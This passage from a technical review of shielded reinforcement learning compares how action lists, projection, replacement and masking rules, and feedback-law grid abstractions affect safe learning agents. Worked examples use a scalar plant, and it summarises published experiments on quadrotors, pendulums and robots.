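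Tang and Agrawal's results on list length matter most for shields. Performance was best with 7 to 15 values per dimension. It fell drastically with two values, because the agents lacked fine enough control, but only slightly with about 50. Longer lists make the learning signal noisier, but Tang and Agrawal's simplified analysis suggests that the noise grows as (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of values. This is 0.5 for two values, 0.91 for 11 and 0.98 for 50, so most of the increase comes before 11 values. Compared with the Gaussian policy, computing time was 20 per cent higher with 11 values and 140 per cent higher with 100.

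By this standard, three accelerations are few for a car. The mobile robot's 85 commands combine five speeds, which is also few, and 17 turning rates, which is plenty. But the standard comes from agents that could always choose any action. Under a shield, the number of actions still allowed near the boundary matters too. For example, the shield allows only three of the scalar plant's 11 inputs in the outermost cells.

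In Tang and Agrawal's method, the network chooses a value for each dimension independently, so longer lists add few outputs. A humanoid with 17 joints and 11 values per joint has about 5 × 10¹⁷ combinations, but the network needs only 187 outputs. A shield's abstraction must cover every combination, which means 14,641 for a system with four inputs, such as a quadrotor, and 11 values per input. The shield will therefore usually limit the length of the list long before the learner does.

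Independent choices also fit badly with a safe-action table. Near an obstacle, the table may allow a robot to drive fast to the left or slowly to the right but not fast to the right. Separate masks for speed and turning rate cannot represent this rule. With 85 commands, the agent can multiply the separate probabilities and mask the forbidden combinations. With many more commands, it could first choose a speed that has at least one safe turning rate, and then choose one of those turning rates. Tang and Agrawal mention that Metz and colleagues (2018) handled large action spaces this way, but succeeded only on problems with relatively few dimensions. The same method could refine a single input from coarse to fine. The agent would first choose a range of braking forces that contains a safe sample, then a narrower range within it, until it reached one value.

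### Three actions against a continuous range

*Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) compares a short masked list of actions with continuous control in a shielded setting. Wang built a safety layer for a learned program that drives a car on a highway with continuous actions. The layer uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from danger, to limit how quickly the car may approach that danger. If an action breaks this limit, the layer changes it to the nearest one that does not.

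According to Krasowski and colleagues, Wang compared this layer with an agent that chose from a masked list of three actions, and the masked agent reached its goals less often. They suggest that the coarse list may be the cause. The result agrees with Tang and Agrawal's finding that very short lists perform badly, but the agents also differed in how they were kept safe. One could propose any action and had unsafe ones corrected, while the other could choose only safe actions. Separating the two effects would require training the masked agent with, say, 3, 7 and 15 actions under the same safety rules.

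Other evidence suggests that masking itself is not the problem. Krasowski and colleagues also report a comparison by Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) for automated driving, in which agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. That result is about learning speed, while Wang's is about the share of goals reached. Both could be true, because an agent with few actions has less to explore but its best strategy may be worse.

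## Continuous agents whose actions are replaced, projected or masked

Wang's comparison could not separate the effect of a short action list from that of the safety rule. Krasowski and colleagues isolated the rule by computing one safe set for each task, giving it to every agent, and varying only what happens when an agent proposes an unsafe action. Some of their agents output real numbers and others choose from a finite list, so the results also show how continuous and discrete learners compare under the same safe set.

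### One safe set for every agent

In one task the agent balances an inverted pendulum with a single input. In the other it controls a planar quadrotor, a simplified drone that moves only in a vertical plane, and must hover at a target point. The quadrotor's state has six coordinates: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt angle and its rate of change. The agent has one input for thrust and one for tilt, and a random disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on each of the two accelerations.

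Krasowski and colleagues used an existing algorithm to compute a controlled invariant set for each task. The set is a convex polytope containing the states s that satisfy Cs ≤ q, where each row of the matrix C and the matching entry of q describe one flat face. To test an action, the shield computes a region that contains every possible next state. This region is a zonotope, a symmetric polytope with a centre c and a matrix G whose columns give the directions in which it extends. The action passes if

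Cc + |CG|·1 ≤ q

where 1 stands for a vector of ones. The left side measures how far the region reaches towards each face. The test is the successor check from the scalar plant, with a polytope in place of a union of cells. It works for any real-valued action, and no input grid enters the computation.

Krasowski and colleagues ran this test with five learning algorithms: continuous PPO, discrete PPO, TD3, SAC and DQN. TD3 learns a single best action for each state, SAC learns a bell curve over actions with a bonus for keeping it wide, and DQN estimates a value for every action on a list. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from actions chosen by its current policy. TD3, SAC and DQN are off-policy, so they also reuse stored experience from earlier policies. Krasowski and colleagues trained every combination with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

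### Where each rule sends an action

Let A be the full range of actions and B the set of actions that pass the test in the current state. Replacement and projection leave a proposed action a unchanged if it lies in B. Otherwise replacement carries out a uniformly random member of B or the output of a failsafe controller, whatever a was, and projection carries out the member of B closest to a. Masking stretches or shrinks the whole range A onto B, which turns a into

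min B + (a − min A) · (max B − min B) / (max A − min A)

The scalar plant x' = 1.5x + u + w shows the differences. At x = 0.8, the successor check accepts inputs in [−1, −0.3]. If the agent draws its input from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, about 16 per cent of its proposals are safe.

| Rule | Safe proposal −0.5 | Unsafe proposal 0 | Inputs carried out over many draws |
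|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | −0.5 | anything in [−1, −0.3] | 84% spread evenly over [−1, −0.3] |
| Projection | −0.5 | −0.3 | 84% exactly −0.3 |
| Masking | −0.825 | −0.65 | bell curve centred on −0.65 with standard deviation 0.105 |

Projection moves the probability that the agent assigned to unsafe actions onto the boundary of the safe set. Random replacement spreads that probability over the interior, which encourages exploration but makes it harder for the agent to exploit what it has learned. A failsafe controller concentrates it on one action. Masking keeps the shape of the agent's distribution, but it also changes proposed actions that were already safe.

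The concentration of inputs on the boundary also affects the next step. From 0.8, the input −0.3 leads to a state between 0.8 and 1. The safe inputs shrink to [−1, −0.45] at 0.9 and to [−1, −0.6] at 1. An input of −0.65 instead leads to a state between 0.45 and 0.65, where the safe inputs include at least [−1, −0.075]. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that projection left the agent with a very small safe set after it proposed a few unsafe actions in a row. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the boundary and letting the agent learn that distance.

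The masking formula also requires A and B to share a centre. This is impossible in the scalar plant at x = 0.8, because the centre of [−1, 1] is zero, which is unsafe there. The table leaves out this requirement, but the omission is harmless with a single input.

### Recording an overridden action

A learning algorithm trains on records of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. When the agent proposes 0 but the shield carries out −0.3, the programmer has to decide which action to record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options.

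| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposed | as received |
| Penalty | proposed | as received, minus a penalty for the override |
| Safe action | carried out | as received |
| Both | one penalty record and one safe-action record for each override | |

With the naive record, the shield is in effect part of the environment. The agent learns that proposing 0 at this state has the consequences that −0.3 actually has, which consistently describes a slightly different environment. Krasowski and colleagues report a result by Gros and colleagues (2020) that algorithms learning action values, such as DQN, need no correction with this record.

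Recording the safe action describes the physics correctly, but it attributes to the agent an action it did not choose. This is a problem for PPO, which assumes that the recorded actions came from its current policy. In the example, random replacement might execute −0.9, which is three standard deviations from the mean of the agent's action distribution. Projection changes actions less, so the recorded actions fit the policy better. Off-policy algorithms are designed to learn from actions that their current policy did not produce.

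A masked agent normally uses the naive record. With continuous masking, storing the transformed action would be inconsistent because the mask transforms every action, including safe ones.

### Results on the quadrotor

All the shielded agents stayed safe in training and afterwards. The published scores for the quadrotor lie between −1 and 0, and higher is better. Without a shield, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC scored −0.86 to −0.90 after training, with violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent. (The paper's text describes unshielded TD3 as the fastest baseline to converge, which is hard to reconcile with its final score.)

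The table below averages the final scores of the five algorithms for each rule and record.

| Record | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| Penalty | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Safe action | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Both | −0.24 | −0.24 |

Replacement was also the best rule on average during training. For both replacement and projection, the penalty record gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and a constant penalty was enough. The pendulum task was too easy to separate the methods, with nearly every combination scoring between −0.06 and −0.15. The exceptions were PPO agents that used projection with safe-action records, which scored −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete ones.

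The shield intervened often under projection without a penalty. With SAC, it changed about half of all actions under projection, with a score of −0.20, and 5 per cent under random replacement, with a score of −0.15. With discrete PPO, adding the penalty to projection lowered the intervention rate from 46 to 2 per cent and raised the score from −0.34 to −0.24. With continuous PPO, the penalty did not improve the score, which went from −0.31 to −0.33. The standard deviations for PPO were often around 0.1, so a single difference of this size is weak evidence.

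The safe-action record affected on-policy and off-policy algorithms differently, as the theory predicts. With it, PPO scored between −0.42 and −0.44 under both rules, and the shield overrode at least two thirds of the actions. This is probably because the records never contain the unsafe proposals, so nothing discourages the agent from making them. With projection, the off-policy algorithms did slightly better with safe-action records than with naive ones. TD3, for example, improved from −0.25 to −0.21. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty record where possible, and safe-action records only for off-policy learning.

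The results of masking varied most between algorithms. It gave TD3 its best score, −0.16, but continuous PPO one of its worst, −0.43. The paper's intervention rate for masking measures the size of the safe action set, so it can't be compared with the rates for the other rules.

Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection's optimization problem without a solution, so the shield had to fall back on an earlier solution or a failsafe controller. Krasowski and colleagues would choose projection only if a suitable set of constraints already existed. Among the other studies in their survey, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found that a failsafe controller performed better than random replacement in energy management, and Fisac and colleagues (2019) argue that moving as far as possible from danger works better than projection when the real environment is uncertain.

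### Discrete and continuous PPO under the same safe set

The two PPO versions allow a direct comparison between an agent with a finite list of actions and one with a continuous range. The scores are again for the quadrotor.

| Rule and record | Continuous PPO | Discrete PPO |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Random replacement, naive | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Random replacement, penalty | −0.28 | −0.11 |
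| Failsafe controller, naive | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Failsafe controller, penalty | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| Projection, naive | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Projection, penalty | −0.33 | −0.24 |
| Masking, naive | −0.43 | −0.25 |

The discrete agent scored higher in six of the eight rows. Its best shielded result was −0.11, against −0.27 for the continuous agent. Much of the gap arises because discrete PPO learned to hover safely without a shield and continuous PPO did not. The shield mostly helped the continuous agent, which was failing at the task without it, and was at best neutral for the discrete agent.

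This agrees with Tang and Agrawal's finding that discrete actions can outperform a Gaussian policy with PPO. The task also favours discrete actions because the reward barely penalizes jerky inputs. A drone that had to save energy or fly smoothly might benefit more from continuous actions.

The experiment measures only some of the drawbacks of an input grid. Krasowski and colleagues computed the safe set with continuous inputs, so the discrete agent's list of inputs restricted its choices but did not affect which states counted as safe. In a grid-based shield, the same list also determines the winning region. A list long enough for learning can still exclude safe cells from that region, as the spacing of 0.5 did in the band |x| ≤ 0.3.

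### Masks that follow the shape of the safe set

Boxes fit the safe set poorly when the inputs interact. If the inputs of a planar quadrotor are the thrusts of its two rotors, their sum lifts the drone and their difference turns it, so the safe pairs form a slanted region. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three masks for convex safe sets of other shapes. They found boxes unsuitable for the quadrotor task because the computation often found no safe box.

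**The ray mask** draws a line from the centre c of the safe set B through the proposed action a. It shrinks the distance from c by the ratio between the line's length inside B and its length inside the full range A:

a' = c + (length in B / length in A) · (a − c)

In the scalar example the centre is −0.65. The proposal 0 lies to its right, where B extends 0.35 from the centre and A extends 1.65, so the executed action is −0.51. The proposal 1 becomes −0.3, the edge of the safe set. Because the mapping from A to B is one-to-one and does not depend on the agent's parameters, PPO's learning rule stays the same, and the agent can learn as if its original proposal were the action.

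**The generator mask** represents the safe set as a zonotope with center c and generator matrix G. The agent outputs a vector β with entries between −1 and 1, and the mask applies the input c + Gβ. In the scalar example this is −0.65 + 0.35β. For the planar quadrotor the zonotope is a hexagon with three generators, so the agent outputs three numbers to choose two inputs. A Gaussian distribution over β becomes a Gaussian distribution over the real inputs, with a known formula. Unless G is square and invertible, different outputs can lead to the same input, and the learning rule must account for this.

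**The distributional mask** copies what a discrete mask does. It sets the probability density to zero outside B and rescales the rest:

π'(a) = π(a) / (probability that π assigns to B), for a in B

The example's bell curve keeps its shape on [−1, −0.3] but becomes about six times as high. With several inputs, no simple formula produces samples from such a distribution. The mask therefore starts from a point in B, draws a new point along a random direction with the right probability, and repeats this N³ times for N inputs. Stolz and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant when they computed the learning signal. They suggest that the resulting bias may explain why this mask learned somewhat more slowly.

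The experiments compared the masks with unshielded PPO and with random replacement on four tasks. In the first, a point has to reach a goal behind an obstacle. In the second and third, a quadrotor has to hover; one quadrotor is planar, and the other has twelve state coordinates and four inputs. In the fourth, a two-legged walker has a limit on the combined strength of its six inputs, which models a battery. Each method's settings were tuned separately. The table gives mean returns after training, and higher values are better.

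| Method | Goal behind obstacle | Planar quadrotor | Full quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

The masks and random replacement performed practically equally on the two quadrotors, but masking was clearly better on the other two tasks. The walker's unmasked agent did badly because only about 8 per cent of the action space respects the power limit, and every violation ended the run. Without the limit, ordinary PPO scored 2,178, but only 0.05 per cent of its actions would have met it.

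With random replacement, the agent on the obstacle task often reached the goal during training, when it sampled actions from its policy's distribution. After training, Stolz and colleagues used the centre of that distribution instead, and the agent never reached the goal in the ten runs they plotted.

These masks slow training, mostly because the safe action set changes with every state and the shield has to compute it by optimization. On the obstacle task, training took 0.05 hours without a mask, 0.7 with the generator mask and 0.9 with the ray mask. Random replacement took about as long as the masks, at 0.8 hours. On the walker task, the safe set never changes, so the extra time comes from the masks themselves. Training took 0.35 hours without a mask, 0.56 with the generator mask and 0.96 with the ray mask. Stolz and colleagues left out the distributional mask because they estimated it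 would take about 60 hours.

*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) replaces the distributional mask's constant denominator with more accurate numerical estimates. It also speeds up sampling and makes it differentiable, so that the mask works with SAC. Performance improved significantly on three benchmark tasks, which suggests that the earlier version was limited by its crude estimates rather than by truncating the distribution.

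### Why a list of points does not fit these masks

All three masks from Stolz and colleagues assume that the safe set is convex, meaning that every action between two safe actions is also safe. Stolz and colleagues list tasks with several separate safe sets as a limitation. For the robot in front of a pillar, the ray from the common centre of the two safe sets starts at an action that causes a collision.

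A safe-action table is a more extreme case, because each entry is an isolated point. At x = 0.8 with an input spacing of 0.2, the table contains −1, −0.8 and −0.6. The ray mask would multiply every distance by zero and always apply the centre. If the table had the four entries from −1 to −0.4, the centre would be −0.7, which is not in the table. The generator mask would have the same problem, since a single point is a zonotope whose generators are all zero.

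The distributional mask fails because a bell curve assigns zero probability to any finite list of points, so the formula divides by zero. The agent can instead weight each entry by the height of its bell curve there. In the example, this gives −1 a probability of 2 per cent, −0.8 a probability of 17 per cent and −0.6 a probability of 81 per cent. The result is an ordinary discrete mask whose learning signal is easy to compute exactly, and the network still outputs only a centre and a width. However, the agent can no longer choose actions between the entries, and its probabilities are still limited to the single peak of the bell curve.

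A grid-based shield would need an interval or a zonotope of safe inputs for the current state to use the ray or generator mask. Input boxes and the margins around table entries both provide such sets. For the cell [0.8, 1], the margin around the entry −1 gives the interval [−1, −0.6], which either mask can use. If a table yields several separate intervals, the agent could first choose one and then an action inside it. Stolz and colleagues mention policies that mix discrete and continuous choices as future work.

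### Many proposals, one action

Projection maps many proposals to the same safe action, which removes information that the agent needs for learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing. In the scalar example, every proposal above −0.3 becomes −0.3. The next state and the reward are the same whether the agent proposed −0.29 or 1, so the agent cannot tell which was closer to being safe. With several inputs, this happens to all proposals on a line perpendicular to a face of the safe set. At a corner, a wedge of proposals maps to a single action.

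The effect depends on where the programmer places the projection. If it is part of the environment, the agent learns from naive records. TD3 and similar algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of every action, and they adjust the policy's output in the direction that raises this estimate. The true values are constant for actions beyond −0.3, so a perfect critic would give the policy no direction there.

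If the projection is part of the policy, the critic receives only safe actions, and the gradient must pass back through the projection. In the example, the projection is min(u, −0.3), whose slope is 1 for safe proposals and 0 for unsafe ones, so the gradient for an unsafe proposal is zero. With several inputs, only the gradient component perpendicular to the face of the safe set vanishes, so the policy can still move along the boundary but not inwards.

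Markgraf and colleagues show that the best achievable value is the same whether the projection is inside the policy or the environment, but that learning differs. A learned critic is a smooth approximation, so it usually has some slope where the true values are flat, whereas the projection's zero slope is exact and always present. They therefore expected more trouble with the projection inside the policy, and tested this on a pendulum, a quadrotor, an energy management task that weighs indoor temperature against electricity cost, and a navigation task among obstacles. With TD3, the two placements performed almost equally on the pendulum, but the projection inside the environment was clearly better on the other three tasks, where several runs with the projection inside the policy failed to converge.

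For some algorithms the placement makes no difference. A2C, an older relative of PPO, samples its actions at random and has a critic that estimates only the value of states. It makes a proposal more likely if the result was better than expected. Both placements use the same proposals and results, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that all updates are then identical. Aliasing still occurs, because all proposals that lead to the same action receive equal credit on average.

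The usual remedy is a penalty in the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

With w = 1, the penalty in the example is 0.09 for proposing 0 and 1.69 for proposing 1, so the agent can again learn which way to change its proposals. The constant penalty that Krasowski and colleagues used is the same for both, so it favours safe proposals over unsafe ones but does not show which unsafe proposal is closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier evidence that penalties proportional to the correction often work better than constant ones.

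When the projection is inside the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the missing gradient, so programmers add the squared correction to the policy's loss instead. This pulls an unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe set but no further, because the correction is zero there. Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that estimates the total of all future penalties. This critic can also move the policy into the interior of the set, away from states where the shield would soon have to step in. It worked better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the energy task, while the simpler term worked better for navigation, where the best actions lie on the boundary. With one of these remedies, TD3 with the projection inside the policy always matched or beat TD3 with a penalty in the environment, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

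Random replacement has its own form of aliasing. Krasowski and colleagues show in their appendix that, in any given state, all unsafe proposals have the same distribution of next states and the same expected reward. The advantage of replacement in their runs must therefore come from something else, plausibly the extra room it leaves for the next step.

### Current practice

Projection remains a common choice despite these results. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) list ray masking and truncated distributions among the alternatives but choose projection to the boundary "for simplicity". They trained PPO to steer a vehicle past ten round obstacles and then changed the vehicle's mass and its maximum braking and driving forces. An outdated shield allowed collisions when the brakes became weaker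 or the vehicle heavier. Updating the shield's model removed the collisions without retraining. With a lighter vehicle or a stronger driving force, the updated shield intervened more often, but the reward and the share of goals reached stayed similar or improved. Brorholt and colleagues likewise found that the number of interventions is a poor measure of lost performance, although Krasowski and colleagues often saw low intervention rates and high rewards together.

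Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, built projection into PPO for a simulated four-legged robot. A neural network estimates whether the robot will stay upright over the next steps, and the shield makes the smallest change to the action that keeps this estimate from falling too quickly. Because there is only one constraint, the projection has a closed formula. Another training term, similar to the squared-correction term above, trains the policy to need fewer corrections. The method reduced falls under disturbances and kept returns competitive. Because the safety estimate is learned from data, the shield doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that an invariant set or a grid provides.

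### Applying the rules to a grid-based shield

None of these experiments used a grid. The advice about records should still carry over unchanged, because it concerns the learner, which faces the same choice whenever a shield changes its action. The advice about projection needs more care, because the nearest-entry rule behaves differently from projection onto a convex set.

If the table allows −1, −0.8 and −0.6 at x = 0.8, every proposal above −0.7 becomes −0.6, and every proposal between −0.9 and −0.7 becomes −0.8. The rule is a step function, so its slope is zero for safe and unsafe proposals alike. If the rule were part of the policy, the policy would receive no gradient through the shield. If it were part of the environment, the critic would have to learn a step function. A penalty on the squared correction would restore a gradient, but it would also pull the agent towards the grid points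 in open space, where there is no danger.

The successor check removes the staircase for all the proposals it accepts, but a jump remains at the edge. The check accepts −0.3 but rejects −0.29, which the shield replaces with the nearest table entry, −0.6, so the squared-correction penalty jumps from 0 to about 0.1. This replacement has one advantage over projection to −0.3. It leads to a state between 0.5 and 0.7, where the safe inputs include at least [−1, −0.15], whereas after projection they could shrink to [−1, −0.6].

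A smaller correction is possible without a solver. As Krasowski and colleagues describe, Shao and colleagues (2021) draw several random actions near an unsafe proposal, test each one, and use the safe action closest to the proposal. If none passes, a failsafe controller takes over. In a grid-based shield, the successor check could test the actions and the table could supply the failsafe action. The method would also work if the safe inputs formed several separate sets, but each action drawn would require an additional check.

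The scores are less likely to carry over than the methods. In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, the target lies well inside the safe set, so an agent that avoids interventions also performs well. For a robot that has to pass close to obstacles, avoiding interventions conflicts with doing the task well. In the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues, every penalty and extra loss term slightly lowered A2C's returns. A coarse grid worsens this conflict because it forbids some safe states, so a penalty teaches the agent to keep its distance from a boundary that is already too far from the obstacle.

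## Abstractions that keep the input continuous

The successor check lets an agent use inputs between the samples, but only if a winning region exists. With the input grid {−1, 1}, the plant x' = 1.5x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1 had none. Some abstractions avoid this problem by dropping the input grid. Their actions are rules that compute an input from the exact state, so the algorithm can use the actuator's whole range when it decides which cells are safe.

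### Constant inputs and feedback laws

A feedback refinement relation carries a proof about cells over to the real system. Under this relation, an action in the finite model is itself an input, so every state in a cell gets the same input. Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues (2024), who study an alternative in *Memoryless concretization relation*, note that this suits a controller that can observe only the cell but is a major restriction if the controller knows the exact state.

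In the scalar plant, the constant input 0 sends the cell [0.2, 0.4] to [0.2, 0.7], which overlaps three cells of width 0.2. The feedback law u = −1.5x applies −0.3 at the left edge and −0.6 at the right edge. It sends the cell to [−0.1, 0.1], because it cancels the effect of the starting point and leaves only the disturbance. Any constant input leaves a spread of 0.5, however fine the input grid.

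A law can also cancel part of the spread. If c is the centre of a cell of width h and the law is u = l + k(x − c), the next states fill an interval of length

|1.5 + k|·h + 0.2

A constant input has k = 0, and complete cancellation requires k = −1.5. But a law with slope k uses inputs that span a range of |k|·h, all of which must lie within [−1, 1]. In the cell [0.8, 1], the law u = −1.5x would require inputs down to −1.5, which the actuator cannot produce. The law u = −0.85 − 1.5(x − 0.9) stays between −1 and −0.7 and sends the cell into [0.4, 0.6], which is exactly one cell. The constant input −1 sends it into [0.1, 0.6].

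One law can often do the work of several constants:

| Set in which the plant must stay | Constant inputs needed | One law that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 2 | u = −0.6x |
| [−0.3, 0.3] | 3 | u = −1.5x |
| [−0.1, 0.1] | no finite number is enough | u = −1.5x |

With u = −0.6x, the next state is 0.9x + w, which never leaves [−1, 1]. In the last row, the set is only as wide as the disturbance range, so a constant input could keep the next state inside the set from a single point but not from an interval.

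### The memoryless concretization relation

Concretization turns a controller for the finite model into one for the real system. In the relation of Calbert and colleagues, an action s of the finite model can be an instruction such as "move to the next cell on the left" instead of an input. The relation holds if, for every state x in a cell c and every action s available in c, there is a real input u such that every cell containing a possible next state from x under u is among the successors listed for c and s.

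In this definition, the input u is chosen after x, so it may depend on x, whereas feedback refinement fixes u before x. The maximal interface is the set of all inputs that meet the condition for a given state, cell and action, and a controller may apply any of them.

One example is a point that moves along a line segment by x' = x + u and must reach exactly 0. The model has three cells: the negative states, 0 itself, and the positive states. A constant input shifts every state in a cell equally, so at most one of them lands on 0, and the finite problem has no solution. Smaller cells would not help, because a shift never narrows an interval to a point. The law u = −x takes every state to 0 in one step. If both outer cells use this law as their action, each action has a single successor cell and the problem becomes trivial.

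The relation is "memoryless" because the controller needs only the current state. This property can fail when cells overlap. In a second example with five states, the system must get from state 1 to state 5 while avoiding state 3, and state 2 lies in two cells. The plan passes through one of these cells, but in the other the same action corresponds to a different input, which leads from state 2 to state 3. An older and looser condition, the alternating simulation relation, permits such a model because it requires only that the next state lie in some listed successor cell. The controller then has to remember which cell the plan is in. The memoryless relation requires the model to list every cell that contains the next state, which removes the ambiguity but also one of the example's two solutions.

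Longer lists of successors can take more computation. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) covers a plane with overlapping discs and computes the successors of one disc. The looser relation needs four discs, enough to cover the region where the system could land, while the memoryless relation needs all 15 discs that touch that region.

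A shield that enforces only safety can use the shorter list without any memory. The next state is certain to lie in at least one winning cell, and every winning cell has a safe action, so the shield can pick any winning cell that contains the current state, whichever cell an earlier plan used. A controller that must reach a goal does need to remember the plan, because changing cells at random could make it cycle without reaching the goal.

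Calbert, Girard and Jungers also describe a "feedforward" relation, in which the controller fixes the next cell before it reads the exact state. This works if feedback can make neighbouring trajectories converge, and the algorithm then needs to simulate only one point per cell. For a power converter with this kind of stability, Calbert and colleagues report that their software, Dionysos.jl, built the abstraction in 0.63 seconds instead of 1.24.

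### Feedback laws as abstract actions

The relations define what a valid abstraction is, but they do not say how to find good laws. Calbert, Egidio and Jungers (2024) do this in *Smart abstraction based on iterative cover and non-uniform cells*. Their cells are overlapping ellipsoids, and each action is a law of the form

u = K(x − c) + l

where c is the centre of the ellipsoid, K is a matrix and l is a constant input. Each law sends its whole ellipsoid into one other ellipsoid, whatever the disturbance does. The algorithm builds the abstraction backwards from the goal:

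1. Place an ellipsoid inside the target region.
2. Pick a new state at random and find the nearest existing ellipsoid.
3. Search for an ellipsoid around the new state, together with a law that sends all of it into the nearest ellipsoid without exceeding the input limits.
4. If the new ellipsoid touches an obstacle, shrink it. The law remains valid, because it worked for every state in the larger ellipsoid.
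5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one ellipsoid contains all the starting states.

Step 3 is a convex optimization problem, which a solver can handle reliably. Its objective balances a large ellipsoid against a low control cost. In the scalar plant, an ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose the existing cell is [0.4, 0.6]. A constant input can send only a single state into this cell, because the disturbance alone fills it, but the law u = 0.5 − 1.5x sends every state from −0.33 to 1 into it.

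For a nonlinear system, Calbert and colleagues replace the dynamics with a linear approximation and treat the error as an extra disturbance. The error bound grows with the square of the distance from the point of approximation, measured in states and inputs together. Strong feedback brings the trajectories closer together but uses a wider range of inputs, which increases the error bound. This trade-off limits how large a cell can be.

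On a two-dimensional nonlinear system, finding one ellipsoid and its control law took 0.018 seconds on average. With almost all the weight on size, the ellipsoid had an area of 6.65. Raising the disturbance bound by half and doubling the nonlinearity reduced the area to 3.82. The full task of reaching a target past an obstacle took 18 seconds and needed 8 cells and 7 transitions. From one starting state, the guaranteed cost was 1,732 and the actual cost was 1,337. Continuing to add and improve cells lowered these costs to 992 and 875.

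They did not time a uniform grid on the same task, so the experiment does not measure the saving. The published benchmarks for Dionysos.jl do not measure it either, because they ran only the software's solver for uniform grids with constant inputs, not its solvers for ellipsoids and feedback laws. The uniform-grid solver took 15 seconds on a path-planning problem that took SCOTS, an established tool, 598 seconds. Calbert and colleagues attribute the difference to SCOTS's data structures.

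### Transition probabilities that depend on a continuous action

The methods so far guard against the worst disturbance. If the disturbance is random, a designer may prefer to limit the probability of an accident. The usual finite model is then a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. When the states are cells, these probabilities vary with the position inside the cell, so an interval Markov decision process stores a lower and an upper bound for each.

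Most algorithms for such models assume a finite list of actions. Delimpaltadakis, Lahijanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Action-Spaces*, make the bounds functions of a continuous action a. For each cell i that the system could reach, low_i(a) and high_i(a) bound the probability of landing there. The algorithm looks for actions that maximize the total reward when an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the bounds. It works backwards from the last time step, and in each cell it must solve

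max over a, min over p, of the sum of p_i · V_i

where V_i is the value of cell i at the next step and p is the adversary's choice.

Their main result removes the inner minimum. Sort the cells from the highest value to the lowest and choose one of them, j, as a pivot. Then, for every p within the bounds, the sum is at least

V_j + sum over i < j of (V_i − V_j)·low_i(a) + sum over i > j of (V_i − V_j)·high_i(a)

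This is because cells before j have higher values than j and receive at least their lower bounds, while cells after j have lower values and receive at most their upper bounds. For one choice of j, the adversary can reach this value exactly by giving the cells before j their lower bounds, the cells after j their upper bounds, and the remaining probability to j. The algorithm therefore maximizes the expression over a for each j and keeps the best result.

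How hard this is depends on the shape of the bounds:

| Set of actions | Lower bounds | Upper bounds | Problem to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | linear | linear | linear programs; a corner is optimal |
| Convex | concave | convex | convex programs |
| Polytope | convex | concave | check the corners; one is optimal |

When a corner is optimal, a discrete list that contains all the corners loses nothing. This does not apply to the scalar plant, where the two extreme inputs −1 and 1 left an empty winning region, because that plant belongs in the middle row. If w is uniformly distributed over [−0.1, 0.1] and the plant is at 0, the probability of staying in [−1, 1] is 1 for inputs from −0.9 to 0.9 and falls to 0.5 at −1 and 1. This function is concave and lowest at the corners.

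The probability of landing in one small cell is harder to handle. As the input increases, this probability rises from zero and then falls back to zero, so it is neither convex nor concave. Delimpaltadakis and colleagues suggest using looser bounds of a suitable shape, or piecewise linear bounds. They name one class of systems that fits directly, in which the action controls the probability of switching between modes.

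Their experiment used a randomly generated model with 25 states, a three-dimensional cylindrical action set, ten time steps, and concave and convex bounds. They compared the continuous method with the usual approach, which uses actions drawn at random from the cylinder. They measured loss as the largest relative shortfall in reward over all states, averaged over repeated runs.

| Actions | Computing time (s) | Loss |
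|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 88 | 16.5% |
| 8 samples | 668 | 7.9% |
| 27 samples | 2,170 | 5.2% |
| 64 samples | 6,225 | 4.6% |
| 125 samples | 9,736 | 4.3% |
| Continuous | 2,212 | 0% |

The continuous method took about as long as using 27 samples, or three per dimension. Using 125 samples instead of 27 took 4.5 times as long and recovered less than one percentage point. Random samples are a weak baseline, since evenly spaced ones would avoid gaps and clusters. The model was also small and did not come from a physical system. The method solves one optimization problem per pivot in every cell, so a grid with 8,400 cells, like the mobile robot's coarsest, would need up to 70 million optimizations per time step, though the algorithm could skip cells that are out of reach.

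### From one controller to a set of safe actions

A shield needs the whole set of safe inputs, but the ellipsoid method returns one control law per cell, and Delimpaltadakis and colleagues compute one best action for each state and time. Used directly as a shield, either method would leave the agent no choice of input.

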